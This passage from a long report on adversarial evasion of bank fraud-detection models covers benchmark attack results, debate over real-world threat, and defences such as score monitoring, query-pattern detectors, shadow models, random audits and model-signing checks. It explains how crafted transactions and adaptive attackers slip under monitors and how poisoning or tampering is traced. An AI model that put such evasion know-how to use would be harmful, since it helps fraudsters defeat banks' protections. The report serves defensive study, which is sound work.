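| Loans (Lending Club) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online card payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The fourth dataset, the anonymised European card payments, has no meaningful rules to check, so filtering made no difference there.

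A lender that relied on filtering out invalid records after an attack would have found about four successful attacks on its loan model. An attacker who kept the records valid from the start could have found almost three thousand with changes of the same size. Filtering measures how often an attack that ignores validity happens to produce a valid record, so it is weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks designed to produce valid records.

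### Why masking helped one attack and ruined the other

Limiting the attacker to editable fields increased successful attacks by 37% on the loan data but reduced them by 95% on the IEEE-CIS payments. Zeng and colleagues attribute this difference to how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on.

A simplified model makes the point clearer. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights wᵢ, and the attacker can move each editable input by at most ε. The largest possible reduction in the score is then:

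ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over the editable inputs)

If the absolute values of the weights add up to 10 and ε is 0.1, an attacker who can change every input can lower the score by up to 1. If the editable inputs account for 8 of that 10, the attacker can still lower it by up to 0.8. If they account for only 0.5, the attacker can lower it by at most 0.05.

In the IEEE-CIS payment data, much of the useful information is in fields that the payment company computes or holds internally. An unconstrained attack reduced the neural network's PR-AUC on these payments from 0.433 to 0.075, but an attack limited to editable fields reduced it only to 0.412. In the loan data, borrowers can influence the loan amount, the term, the stated purpose and their declared income, all of which help to predict default. The neural network's PR-AUC on the loans fell from 0.308 to 0.105 whether or not the attack was limited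 to editable fields.

The overlap explains why the mask barely hindered the attack on the loan model, but not why the number of valid successes rose. With repairs alone, the 2,071 valid successes were 73.2% of all changed answers, so the total was about 2,830. Adding the mask left that total almost unchanged but made every success valid. This is probably because the repair program enforced only the instalment formula, so without the mask the attack could still break other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. Both counts come from credit records, which the mask protects.

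Deciding which fields are editable takes judgement, especially for aggregated features, which an attacker can change only indirectly. Carminati and colleagues changed them through the timing of their transfers. A mask that freezes every aggregated feature will miss such attacks, so the figure of 4.3 may be too low.

### What the benchmark leaves out

FraudBench counts any changed answer as a success, including a good loan that the model now rejects, so the figure of 2,832.3 is not a count of bad loans that were approved. The loan model was also weak before the attack, with a PR-AUC of only 0.308, compared with about 0.20 for a random ranking of the same data. If many loans scored close to the decision threshold, small changes would have been enough to move them across it.

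Zeng and colleagues call tree models such as XGBoost a common choice in production, but none of the constrained attacks targeted XGBoost on its own. CAPGD needs gradients, which XGBoost does not supply. Against XGBoost they used only the unconstrained and filtered forms of Square Attack, a black-box method based on random changes. On the loan data, the unconstrained form changed about 290 of XGBoost's predictions, compared with about 2,800 of the neural network's. This is encouraging for tree models, but other attacks can give very different results. On the European card payments, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but fell to 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which searches for the decision boundary. HopSkipJump normally has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, which may account for part of the gap.

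The choice of rules can change which model looks safest. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the neural network did best under the unconstrained Square Attack, but XGBoost did best after filtering. However, the filtered result barely measures robustness, because the filter had removed most of the harmful records. This left the neural network with a PR-AUC of 0.432, almost exactly its score without an attack.

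Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three runs may be too few for very rare fraud. They used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in each test on the European card payments. They limited the size of each change on a standardised scale, rather than its cost to a criminal or the money it would bring in. The records are static, so no payment in the benchmark affects the score of a later one.

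### The Taobao study

In an older study, *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) used data from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, to attack the neural network it used to find fake purchases. Dishonest sellers pay for fake purchases to make their goods look popular and rise in the rankings, so this fraud is quite different from theft from a bank account.

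The detector's inputs included counts of a buyer's interactions with each category of goods, such as adding an item to the cart, over about 30 days. An attacker can raise these counts by browsing, so the researchers let their attacks add interactions but not remove any. The detector's average precision, a measure much like PR-AUC, was 0.892 before the attack. It fell to 0.726 with up to 10 added interactions, 0.434 with up to 20 and 0.238 with up to 30. Under another limit on the changes, it fell to 0.205.

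These changes were small for some of the accounts. Fraudulent buyers with any recorded interactions had 377 on average, so adding 20 was an increase of about 5%. That was enough to get 54% of the frauds in this group past a detector that would otherwise have caught them.

Taobao used this type of network in its live system, and the 300,000 test transactions came from its real records. Guo and colleagues ran the attack offline, training the network on a sample of the platform's data and then altering the counts in recorded transactions. Taobao's experts reviewed a sample of the changes and judged that fraudsters could make them. The most effective search method worked without knowledge of the network's structure, but it required the exact fraud score for each of many candidates, which a dishonest seller would not see.

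The result also no longer describes Taobao's detector. The company began training it on altered examples in time for its November 2018 shopping festival, before the study appeared. In the same tests, the retrained network's average precision never fell below 0.859.

### Do laboratory attacks overstate the danger?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems, and that companies have therefore given little priority to defences against algorithmic attacks. They reason that a criminal will choose the cheapest method that works. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that, of 88 studies of adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money and none measured the human effort involved.

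Lunghi and colleagues (2023) point out that a fraudster has to pay for stolen cards and cannot see some of the fraud-detection model's inputs, such as the recent number of frauds at a shop's payment terminal. Evasion by trial and error can also take many attempts. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, studied by Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of the field. A similar search against a bank could require hundreds of fraudulent payments, each of which might lead the police to a receiving account.

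The fraud model is also only one part of the fraud system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study models in isolation, while companies run them inside larger systems. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop mass attempts, and the system responds after a delay, so an attacker learns little from the response.

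A bank's rules offer similar protection, but its human reviewers offer less, because a crafted transaction with a low enough score never reaches them.

#### When a hardened model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic argument into a formula. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the resistant model is worth having only if:

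z < pA

If the bank's model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions are attacked, switching to a resistant model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build resistant models, but they accept that this changes when a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary error.

That exception matters for payments. In the invented case, the bank loses €100,000 a day during the attack. If a false alarm costs it €5, a model that stopped the whole attack would justify up to 20,000 extra false alarms a day while the attack lasted. But the bank would have to run the model all the time. If such an attack happened once in ten years, the average loss would be only about €274 a day, and 55 extra false alarms a day would cancel the benefit. Whether to use the model depends heavily on how often these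 attacks happen, and there is no public figure for that.

#### Attacks without gradients

The main reply to the sceptics is that criminals do not need laboratory methods to evade a fraud model. Even Raff and colleagues, who call white-box evasion impractical, regard evasion by attackers with little or partial knowledge as realistic. The black-box attacker in Carminati and colleagues' study needed no gradients and did well with old data and a month of the victim's history.

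A larger budget can also remove some of the obstacles. Lunghi and colleagues note that a fraudster with very many stolen cards could use each one only once while studying the system, so it would matter much less if the bank later blocked a card. They leave open how many cards would make the threat realistic.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because simple imitation can be common even if criminals never run researchers' published algorithms. The cost argument may also weaken, because AI tools can now write and test much of the code that once required a specialist.

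### What criminals are known to do

Fraudsters imitate their victims by copying the details of the victim's browser or device, logging in from a plausible location, or using malware to pay from the victim's own device. These methods can all lower a fraud score, but they also get past passwords and simple rules, so it is often unclear whether the fraudster meant to evade the model.

Card testing, in which criminals make small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work, is similarly ambiguous. The same payments could reveal what a fraud model approves, but a decline might only mean that the card has expired or the account is empty. A burst of small payments is therefore poor evidence that someone is studying the model.

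The clearest documented imitation of customers comes from Taobao. Guo and colleagues show part of a script from a mobile app that browsed like a person and visited unrelated items before buying the target product. Taobao's experts estimated that such services could generate around 200,000 visits a day and promote more than 1,000 items. The script was a deliberate attempt to evade a working fraud detector, but it used ordinary automation, with no sign of gradients or a surrogate model.

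Two thirds of the fraudulent purchases on the same site came from buyers with no recorded interactions, compared with 3.9% of genuine purchases. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers prefer methods that take little effort. In bank transfers, the easiest method may be to persuade the customer to send the money, since the device and login are then genuine.

Well-known cases of AI-enabled fraud also mostly involve deceiving people. An article from the Philadelphia Fed describes an employee in Hong Kong who wired money in 2024 after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. Nothing in the account suggests that the fakes were meant to fool a fraud model. PYMNTS's *When Fraud Becomes the Customer* (2026) warns card issuers that AI can now fake normal customer behaviour as well. PYMNTS produced it with the payments company Paymentology, and it is better evidence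 of what the industry fears than of what criminals have done.

Public catalogues of AI incidents provide little evidence about banks. Raff and colleagues reviewed cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The cases include a malware detector, a spam filter, a translation service and a facial-recognition company, but they are poor evidence about a bank's fraud model. Outsiders could study the malware detector because its maker sold it to home users, whereas a bank runs its model on its own servers. The spam filter is a closer parallel because the data it added to emails helped outsiders build a copy of the model, much as detailed decline messages could help a fraudster.

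Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples in finance or any other field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection.

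### Why so few cases are public

There appears to be no confirmed public case, including from 2025 and 2026, of criminals using adversarial machine learning to evade a bank's fraud model. The closest case is the live test by researchers Cartella and colleagues.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a bank may record a successful evasion as an ordinary missed fraud. Responsibility within the bank is also often divided. MITRE explains that a bank's cyber team looks for technical signs of an attack while its fraud team looks at transaction patterns and financial losses, and that the two use different language. As a result, both teams may fail to describe the event as an attack on a model. In announcing a shared framework for describing financial fraud, MITRE (2026) also notes that differences in detection methods limit the value of the intelligence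 that institutions exchange.

Banks also have good reasons not to describe attacks in detail, since doing so would tell other criminals which transactions had passed and could alarm customers. Cartella and colleagues withheld the details of their live test because publishing a system's weaknesses could cause substantial economic harm. The AI security company HiddenLayer (2024) describes a test of the fraud models at a payment company with more than 50 million users. It says the client received a prioritised list of weaknesses, but does not name the client or give a success rate.

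Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether attacks are rare or merely unreported. So a bank cannot get p in Raff and colleagues' formula from public records, and has to look for signs of evasion in its own transactions.

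## Detecting an attack from automated monitoring

Evasion attacks are rarely reported publicly, so a bank has to look for them in its own data. A shift in inputs or scores can show within minutes or hours. Probing leaves traces while the attacker is still testing the model, but complaints may arrive only weeks after the money is gone. The faster signals need no labels, but a careful attacker can avoid them more easily.

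### Changes in inputs and scores

Banks commonly compare the current distribution of fraud scores, or of a model input, with that of a reference period. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides the scores into bands and calculates:

PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of transactions in band i during the reference period, and aᵢ is the share now. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes as a rule of thumb with no known error rate.

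In the invented case, the attacker adds 400 crafted transfers to a million legitimate ones over ten days. Suppose the bank uses ten score bands that normally hold 10% of traffic each, and all 400 land in the same band. That band's share rises to 10.036% and each of the others falls to 9.996%, which gives a PSI of about 0.0000014. The attacker would need to send about 229,000 crafted transfers to raise the PSI to 0.2.

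Narrower bands help only a little. If all the crafted transfers landed in a band that normally held 0.1% of traffic, the count there would rise from 1,000 to 1,400, but the PSI would still be just 0.00013.

Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem either. With a million transfers and ten equal bands, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.000009, six times what the attack adds. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a standard error for PSI, which lets a bank replace the fixed 0.2 threshold with a statistical test and choose its false-alarm rate. At a rate of 5%, the invented bank's threshold would be about 0.000017. The attack would usually go undetected, and a harmless rise in one band from 10% to 10.2% of transfers would trigger the alarm.

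*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that standard tests detect minuscule changes when samples are large. It discusses an alternative that tests whether a change exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. This would prevent many pointless alarms, but these tests compare whole distributions, and any threshold large enough to ignore ordinary variation would also hide evasion that copies normal behaviour.

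The reference period also matters. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a monitor built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai that compares the scores of the latest half-day of transactions with those of the previous three days. This suits sudden attacks, but if an attack continues at a steady rate, after three and a half days its transactions appear throughout both periods and the difference disappears. A fixed reference period avoids this problem but becomes outdated as customers' habits change.

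A bank is more likely to detect an attack if it counts a small category of suspicious transfers, such as those to a recipient whom several unrelated customers have just started paying. Forty extra transfers a day go unnoticed among 100,000, but they would stand out among the few in that category.

### Signs of probing

An attacker who learns from approvals and declines has to submit real attempts, and these can form patterns. Each pattern also has innocent explanations.

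| Pattern | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A run of similar attempts | Someone is changing one detail at a time | An app retries a failed payment |
| A decline, then an approval after a small change | Someone is looking for the threshold | A customer corrects a mistyped amount |
| Amounts clustered just below a limit | Someone has found the limit | Customers know a published limit |
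| Unrelated customers share a new recipient or a device | One person controls several accounts | A new school collects fees, or a family shares a computer |

If the hypothetical attacker used ten receiving accounts, each would collect an average of 40 transfers and €100,000 from about eight customers. Using a different receiving account for each victim would remove this pattern but require 80 accounts.

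#### Lessons from card testing

Card testing is the best-documented kind of probing in payments, although criminals usually do it to find working cards rather than to study a fraud model. At the peak of a wave in 2022, Stripe, a payment company, blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. The dozens of rate limiters it introduced, which cap requests in a short period, blocked nearly 40 million card-testing transactions that year. Card networks do not label card testing, so Stripe had to develop its own way to label these payments before it could train a model to detect them.

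A later model has more context about each payment because it considers recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant together. Stripe says this model raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%, and Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* reports a rise from 59% to 97%. These results concern mass testing, which is much more repetitive than a patient search for a bank's threshold.

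Test payments can give either a few days' or many months' warning. Visa (2025) reports that accounts exposed to enumeration, the systematic testing of card numbers, have 22 times the usual fraud rate. Of the exposed accounts that were later defrauded, 33% were first defrauded within five days of the approved test. However, Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) examined card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to enumeration at least 12 months earlier. A bank should therefore react quickly to a successful test and keep a record of it for well over a year.

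Attackers can also spread their attempts over many merchants, so that no single merchant or bank receives enough of them to notice. A card network can combine the attempts to make the attack easier to detect. In the second half of 2025, losses linked to enumeration were 16% lower than a year earlier, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), which credits the company's network-wide blocking for much of the decline.

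#### Detectors of repeated queries

Researchers have built detectors that store a model's earlier inputs and look for runs of near-copies. The measured results come from tests on image classifiers, where an attacker typically sends hundreds or thousands of slightly altered pictures.

The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) first groups similar queries by comparing randomly chosen parts of them. It then checks whether the model's scores within each group depend on earlier scores in the sequence. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Frames from a security camera also resemble one another, but their scores should show no such trend.

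The table compares this method with an older detector, Blacklight, which relies on similarity alone. Each cell gives the average true-positive rate, followed by the false-positive rate, over five attacks.

| Detector | Small images (CIFAR-10) | Larger images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 0.97, 0.31 | 0.91, 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned by the researchers | 0.67, 0.00 | 0.54, 0.00 |
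| Two-step detector | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.06 |

On average, the two-step detector identified an attack within 20 queries on the small images and 45 on the larger ones. The paper defines the false-positive rate inconsistently, sometimes as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and sometimes as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The difference would matter greatly to a bank. Under the first definition, a 6% rate would give the invented bank 6,000 false alarms a day.

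Attackers can hide from detectors that look for similar queries by mixing in harmless queries or dividing their own among accounts. To catch the second tactic, a detector must compare each query with past queries from all accounts. More advanced attackers study the detector itself. If it visibly rejects queries that are too similar, they can learn how different the next one must be.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence against this kind of attacker. The detector links each query to the most similar earlier ones and analyses the shape of the resulting network, because an attack tends to branch out from one query and then advance to the next. The adaptive attack succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight, 87.72% against another older detector and 4.08% against the new one. The new detector's false-positive rate was 0.04%, which would mean about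 40 false alarms a day at the invented bank.

These rates may not carry over to payments, because unrelated photographs are rarely near-copies, whereas thousands of customers may pay the same rent on the same day. Looking for a trend in the scores could still help, because the bank knows the score of every attempt even when the attacker sees only an approval or decline. FRAUD-RLA, the trial-and-error attack described earlier, needed hundreds of attempts to reach its higher success rates, so a detector that worked within 45 attempts could interrupt it early. The detector would have to connect attempts made with many different cards.

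An attacker who tests transfers on a surrogate model may leave no record of those tests at the bank, because the testing happens on the attacker's own computer and the bank receives only the finished transfers.

### A second model running silently

A bank can run a second fraud model that scores every transaction but does not affect decisions. Companies often do this to test a possible replacement. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of the payment company Adyen, which runs such "ghost" models to find where they differ from the live one. If the second model starts giving high fraud scores to transfers that the live model approves, someone may have found a weakness in the live model.

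How well this works depends on whether the two models share that weakness. Solozobov considers disagreement between models the most promising signal of evasion, but acknowledges that nobody has validated it at scale. The attack experiments described earlier gave mixed results. In one test by Carminati and colleagues, altered frauds almost always got past a neural network, but a random forest would have flagged about 84% of them. In the experiment by Fok and colleagues, 34 of the 36 frauds that got past one model also got past a second, so a silent second model would have revealed only two.

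A bank can improve its chances of detecting an attack by giving the second model different features or training data, because a copy trained on the same records will probably make many of the same mistakes. However, neither model can learn from unreported fraud, and keeping both up to date is expensive.

Suppose the example bank's second model normally flags 60 transfers a day that the live model approves. During the attack, it also flags half of the 40 daily crafted transfers, raising the total to 80. Such a count varies randomly by about eight a day, so the increase would probably become clear within a few days. Investigators who reviewed all 80 would see 20 crafted transfers each day.

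If the second model recognised only 5% of the crafted transfers, the daily total of disagreements would rise from 60 to 62, and nobody would notice. The reviewers could still find the two crafted transfers among the 62, so examining the disagreements is better than only counting them.

### Reviewing a random sample of approved payments

Random review can detect an attack that every model misses. The bank selects approved payments at random, and investigators check each one, asking the customer if necessary. A crafted transaction is as likely to be selected as any other approved payment, whatever its score.

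If the bank reviews a share q of approved transfers and reviewers recognise a share r of the crafted ones they see, the chance of finding at least one of 400 is:

1 − (1 − qr)⁴⁰⁰

The table applies this to the ten days of the invented attack.

| Share sampled | Reviews in ten days | Expected crafted transfers in sample | Chance of finding one if reviewers recognise all | Chance if they recognise half |
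|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 4 | 98% | 87% |

A 0.5% sample means about 500 reviews a day, compared with the 200 flagged transfers the bank already reviews. Investigators may also be unable to recognise the fraud from the transaction record alone, because a crafted transfer resembles the customer's normal payments. Asking the customer is more reliable, unless a fraudster has convinced them that the payment is genuine.

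Finding one fraud also doesn't reveal an attack, because the invented bank's model already misses 40 ordinary frauds a day, or 400 over the same ten days. A 0.5% sample would therefore contain about two missed frauds without the attack and four with it. If the bank raised an alarm at five or more, it would have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal ten-day period but only a 37% chance of detecting the attack. Investigators would learn more from tracing each fraud's recipient and device to other payments than from the count alone.

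A clean sample is also weak evidence that there is no attack. If 5,000 reviews that were always accurate found no fraud, the bank could be 95% confident only that fraud made up less than about 0.06% of approved transfers, which is still above the 0.04% that the crafted transfers make up.

The bank can find more crafted transfers by sampling risky groups more heavily. Suppose that roughly 50,000 payments over the ten days exceed €1,000 and go to new beneficiaries, and that these include all the crafted transfers. If the bank drew its 5,000 reviews from that group alone, they would include about 40 crafted transfers instead of two. An attacker might avoid the group, so the bank should still select some reviews at random from all payments.

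Randomly auditing more payments can reduce the total review workload, up to a point. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* simulated a policy that lets a model approve payments automatically only where random audits show that fraud is rare enough. On the IEEE-CIS online payments, with labels arriving after three days, people had to review 27.0% of all payments when 5% were audited. At a 10% audit rate, the total fell to 23.2% because the extra evidence allowed the model to approve more payments. At 30%, it rose to 37.6% because the audits themselves added to the workload.

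Those audit rates do not suit the invented bank. The simulation allowed up to 2% of automatically approved payments to be fraudulent, 25 times the 0.08% that the invented bank misses even during the attack. It also took the correct answers from the dataset, while a real reviewer can be wrong.

### Complaints and chargebacks

Complaints and chargebacks eventually provide the labels that all the other signals lack, but the longer they take to arrive, the more money is lost. The hypothetical attacker takes €100,000 a day, so the loss is about €200,000 if the first victim complains after two days and about €700,000 if nobody complains for a week.

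The first complaint may not reveal an attack. Suppose the bank normally receives 40 complaints a day about ordinary missed frauds, and the 80 victims each complain once, seven days after their first fraudulent transfer. This adds eight complaints a day, which is close to the normal daily variation of about six. The total increase would take about six days of complaints to reach three times its random variation, which would be on day 13, three days after the attack ended.

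Grouping complaints by recipient, device and amount is a faster way to detect an attack than waiting for the total number of complaints to rise. If two customers report transfers of €2,500 to the same account, investigators have a reason to search for other affected customers.

The bank can also compare complaint counts for different days' payments after the same number of days. If 30% of complaints about a day's payments normally arrive within three days, 12 complaints by then suggest an eventual total of 40, and 18 suggest 60. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* lists this as one of seven kinds of substitute signal. The comparison fails if reporting habits change or if victims of crafted transactions notice more slowly than other victims, which is plausible when the payments look normal.

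#### Monitoring before the labels arrive

Two 2026 studies by Solozobov tested how much a bank can learn before labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* used 590,540 payments from the IEEE-CIS data. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored its inputs, scores and uncertainty over five later periods.

The monitor detected the change in all five periods when random noise was added to three inputs, including the amount. It did the same when inputs and labels were altered together. When the inputs were left alone and a growing share of frauds was relabelled as genuine, the monitor detected nothing in any of the five periods, although the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2% by the last one.

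Neither result is surprising. The noise raised the PSI for the inputs to between 12.9 and 15.1, far above the alarm threshold of 0.25. The monitor could not have detected the relabelling because it used only inputs and model outputs, which had not changed. A real evasion attack falls between these cases, because crafted transactions change the inputs, but by far too little for this kind of monitor to detect.

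The companion study by Solozobov used 1.37 million Lending Club loans from 2008 to 2018. Again, changing only the labels had no effect on any of the four measures. The study also showed how ordinary change can mask a warning. When a model was trained on 2008 loans and never updated, the PSI for the inputs was above 0.5 in every later year, and from 2012 all four alarms were on every year without any simulated fault. This was a deliberately harsh test, since most lenders would update their model sooner.

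Another method estimates a model's performance from its own scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their sum over approved payments is the expected number of missed frauds. Evasion makes the scores of fraudulent payments too low, so the method undercounts them. If each of the 400 crafted transfers has a score of 0.01, the method counts them as four expected frauds.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* proves that the problem is more general. Suppose a bank knows everything about its latest approved payments except their outcomes. Its records would look the same whether all or none of those payments were fraudulent. The bank therefore cannot bound its current fraud rate without assuming something about how quickly fraud can change. Random reviews reveal some outcomes, but they take time and cover only past payments.

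Solozobov suggests checking true labels at intervals of less than about 30 days. The figure depends on his assumption about how quickly old evidence loses its value, and he presents it as a hypothesis to test. The whole invented attack would fit between two monthly checks, so a bank worried about evasion would need continuous sampling.

### Alert thresholds and false alarms

Alert thresholds involve the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as decision thresholds. On three of their five datasets, Pinto and colleagues raised an alarm whenever the difference between recent and earlier scores exceeded 95% of its past values. They lowered the threshold to 85% on the other two, where they expected more unusual events. Even in a stable system, about 5% of values would set off an alarm at the higher threshold and about 15% at the lower one.

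The datasets held more than 22 million online transactions in total. Data scientists assessed 52 reports from alarms and 48 from quiet periods, without knowing which was which. They rated the alarm reports as statistically significantly more likely to be real, but did not see significantly clearer patterns in the transactions. An alarm of this kind can show that something has changed without giving investigators much idea of what to look for.

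In one dataset, the company's release of a new fraud model also caused a lasting shift in the monitor's readings. The researchers used the lowered threshold throughout and suspected that it had produced extra false alarms before the release. A bank should set a new baseline after each release and expect its score alarms to be less reliable until it has collected enough data.

False alarms become more likely when a bank watches many signals. If each of 20 independent signals has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 18%. Checking the same signal repeatedly has a similar effect. Sequential tests accumulate evidence over time and limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, but they still depend on a correct description of normal behaviour.

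Combining signals for the same transaction can reduce false alarms much more than raising every threshold. Suppose a second model and a shared-recipient check each flag 0.1% of genuine transfers at the invented bank, or 100 a day. If the two were independent, only one genuine transfer every ten days would set off both. Real signals overlap, so the number would be higher, but investigators could still check those transfers first. The bank can send alerts from only one signal to a slower queue, where they stay available if a complaint later names the same account.

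## Confirming evasion and checking that the model was not altered

A bank can learn from alarms and complaints that fraud is getting through, but not why. Criminals may be shaping their transfers to get past the model, customers' habits may have changed, or somebody may have altered the model, its settings or its data. The bank needs to know the cause because restoring the approved model would fix a replaced file but would not stop evasion.

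### Possible causes and their evidence

Evasion, poisoning and tampering leave evidence in different places, and so do accidents.

| Cause | Pattern in payments and scores | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Missed frauds share recipients, devices or timing, while the model catches other frauds at its usual rate | Everything matches the approved release |
| Ordinary drift | Scores or fraud rates shift gradually among many unconnected customers | Everything matches the approved release |
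| Broken data feed | One feature changes abruptly for all customers, or for everyone using one app | The model matches, but its inputs differ from the source records |
| Changed threshold or rule | Scores look normal, but the bank approves transfers that it used to check | The settings differ from the approved ones, now or earlier in the change log |
| Poisoned training data | Frauds of one kind start to pass when a new model goes live | The model matches, but its training data include planted or mislabelled payments |
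| Replaced model file | Scores change at a time when nobody approved a release | The hash or signature check fails |
| Insider | Any of the above, or evasion that almost never fails | Access records show an unusual change or download, though every other check may pass |

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partners including the FBI, gives a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. The rule suits poisoning and tampering better than evasion, since the invented attack starts abruptly but shifts the score distribution by less than random variation does. Abrupt changes can also be innocent, as in the guide's example of a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. If a bank's amount field switched from euros to cents, a transfer of €2,500 would reach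 the model as 250,000.

### Records to secure first

Investigators should copy the evidence before anyone changes the fraud system, because a repair can overwrite it. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends making forensic copies before containment, including of the model's weights (its learned numbers), and recording who handles them. The bank can block a recipient's account straight away, because this does not alter the model.

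For each disputed transfer, the bank needs:

- the raw payment record and the time at which it reached the fraud system
- the feature values that the model received
- the score, the decision, and the thresholds and rules in force at that moment
- the model version, the server, and an identifier that links the records in different systems
- the results of any step-up check
- earlier attempts from the same device or account, or to the same recipient, including declined and abandoned ones

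Investigators also need the model file and its signature, the feature code, the software libraries, the training data, and the change and access logs.

Banks are most likely to lose the feature values, because many systems compute them, use them once and discard them. Recomputing them later can give different values. In the earlier example, the customer's seven-day sum was €3,100 when the bank scored the first crafted transfer. The customer might also have made a genuine €400 payment just before that transfer. If that payment reached the fraud system a few minutes late, an investigator would now calculate €3,500. The resulting score might differ from the logged one, which could look like tampering.

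These values need little storage. With 200 eight-byte features per transfer, 100,000 transfers a day would take up about 160 megabytes, or 58 gigabytes a year before compression.

CoSAI also advises keeping an AI model's raw outputs, because many models give different answers to the same input. But most fraud models return the same score for the same features, so investigators can repeat the calculation exactly. If a system chooses among several models at random, it would have to log which ones it used for investigators to do this.

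### Checking the model file

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the running model's file has the same hash as the approved file, the files are identical.

An intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace a stored list of approved hashes. To guard against this, the release team digitally signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but not forge it.

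Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. It uses a single signature to cover a manifest, a list of hashes for all the files that belong to a model, such as its weights, configuration and datasets. A company can sign with its own keys or use Sigstore, a public signing service. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out the verification steps:

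1. Check that the signer is someone the organisation trusts, and that the signature is valid.
2. Read the expected hashes from the signed manifest.
3. Recompute the hashes from the files on disk.
4. Compare them, and accept the model only if every file matches.

CoSAI recommends checking the model for alterations immediately before it loads into memory. During an investigation the model is already running, so the bank must also establish which file each server loaded. Someone could have restored the original file after a server loaded an altered copy. If one of 20 servers ran an altered copy, about 5% of transfers would receive its scores, and checks on the other 19 would not detect it.

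The check can fail without an attack, because saving the model in another format changes its hash, as does an urgent fix that an engineer forgot to sign. A passed check is only as reliable as the protection of the signing key. CoSAI warns that attackers who obtain a key can sign malicious files, as in the SolarWinds attack on a software supplier, and points to short-lived signing certificates as an emerging alternative.

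### Checking thresholds, rules and feature code

An unaltered model can still approve the wrong transfers if the thresholds or rules used with it have changed. These are often stored in a separate system that the model's signature does not cover, so the bank has to compare them with their approved versions.

The comparison must cover the whole period of the losses. Suppose an employee at the invented bank raised the threshold for approval without a step-up check from 0.2 to 0.35 on the first day and restored it on the tenth. The bank would have approved transfers scoring 0.3 without that check, but its current settings would look correct. Only a change log, or the threshold stored with each decision, would reveal the change. The bank should also review any lists of customers or recipients that its rules exempt from checks.

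Feature code needs the same checks, because altered code can give the model false inputs while the model file still passes every hash check. If an altered version stopped counting transfers to new beneficiaries, the example customer's seven-day sum would stay at €600 after five crafted transfers, when it should be €13,100.

### Repeating the calculations

Investigators can test the whole system by repeating its past decisions in a clean environment. For each disputed transfer xᵢ, three equations should hold:

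A₀(xᵢ; Hᵢ) = zᵢ

f₀(zᵢ) = sᵢ

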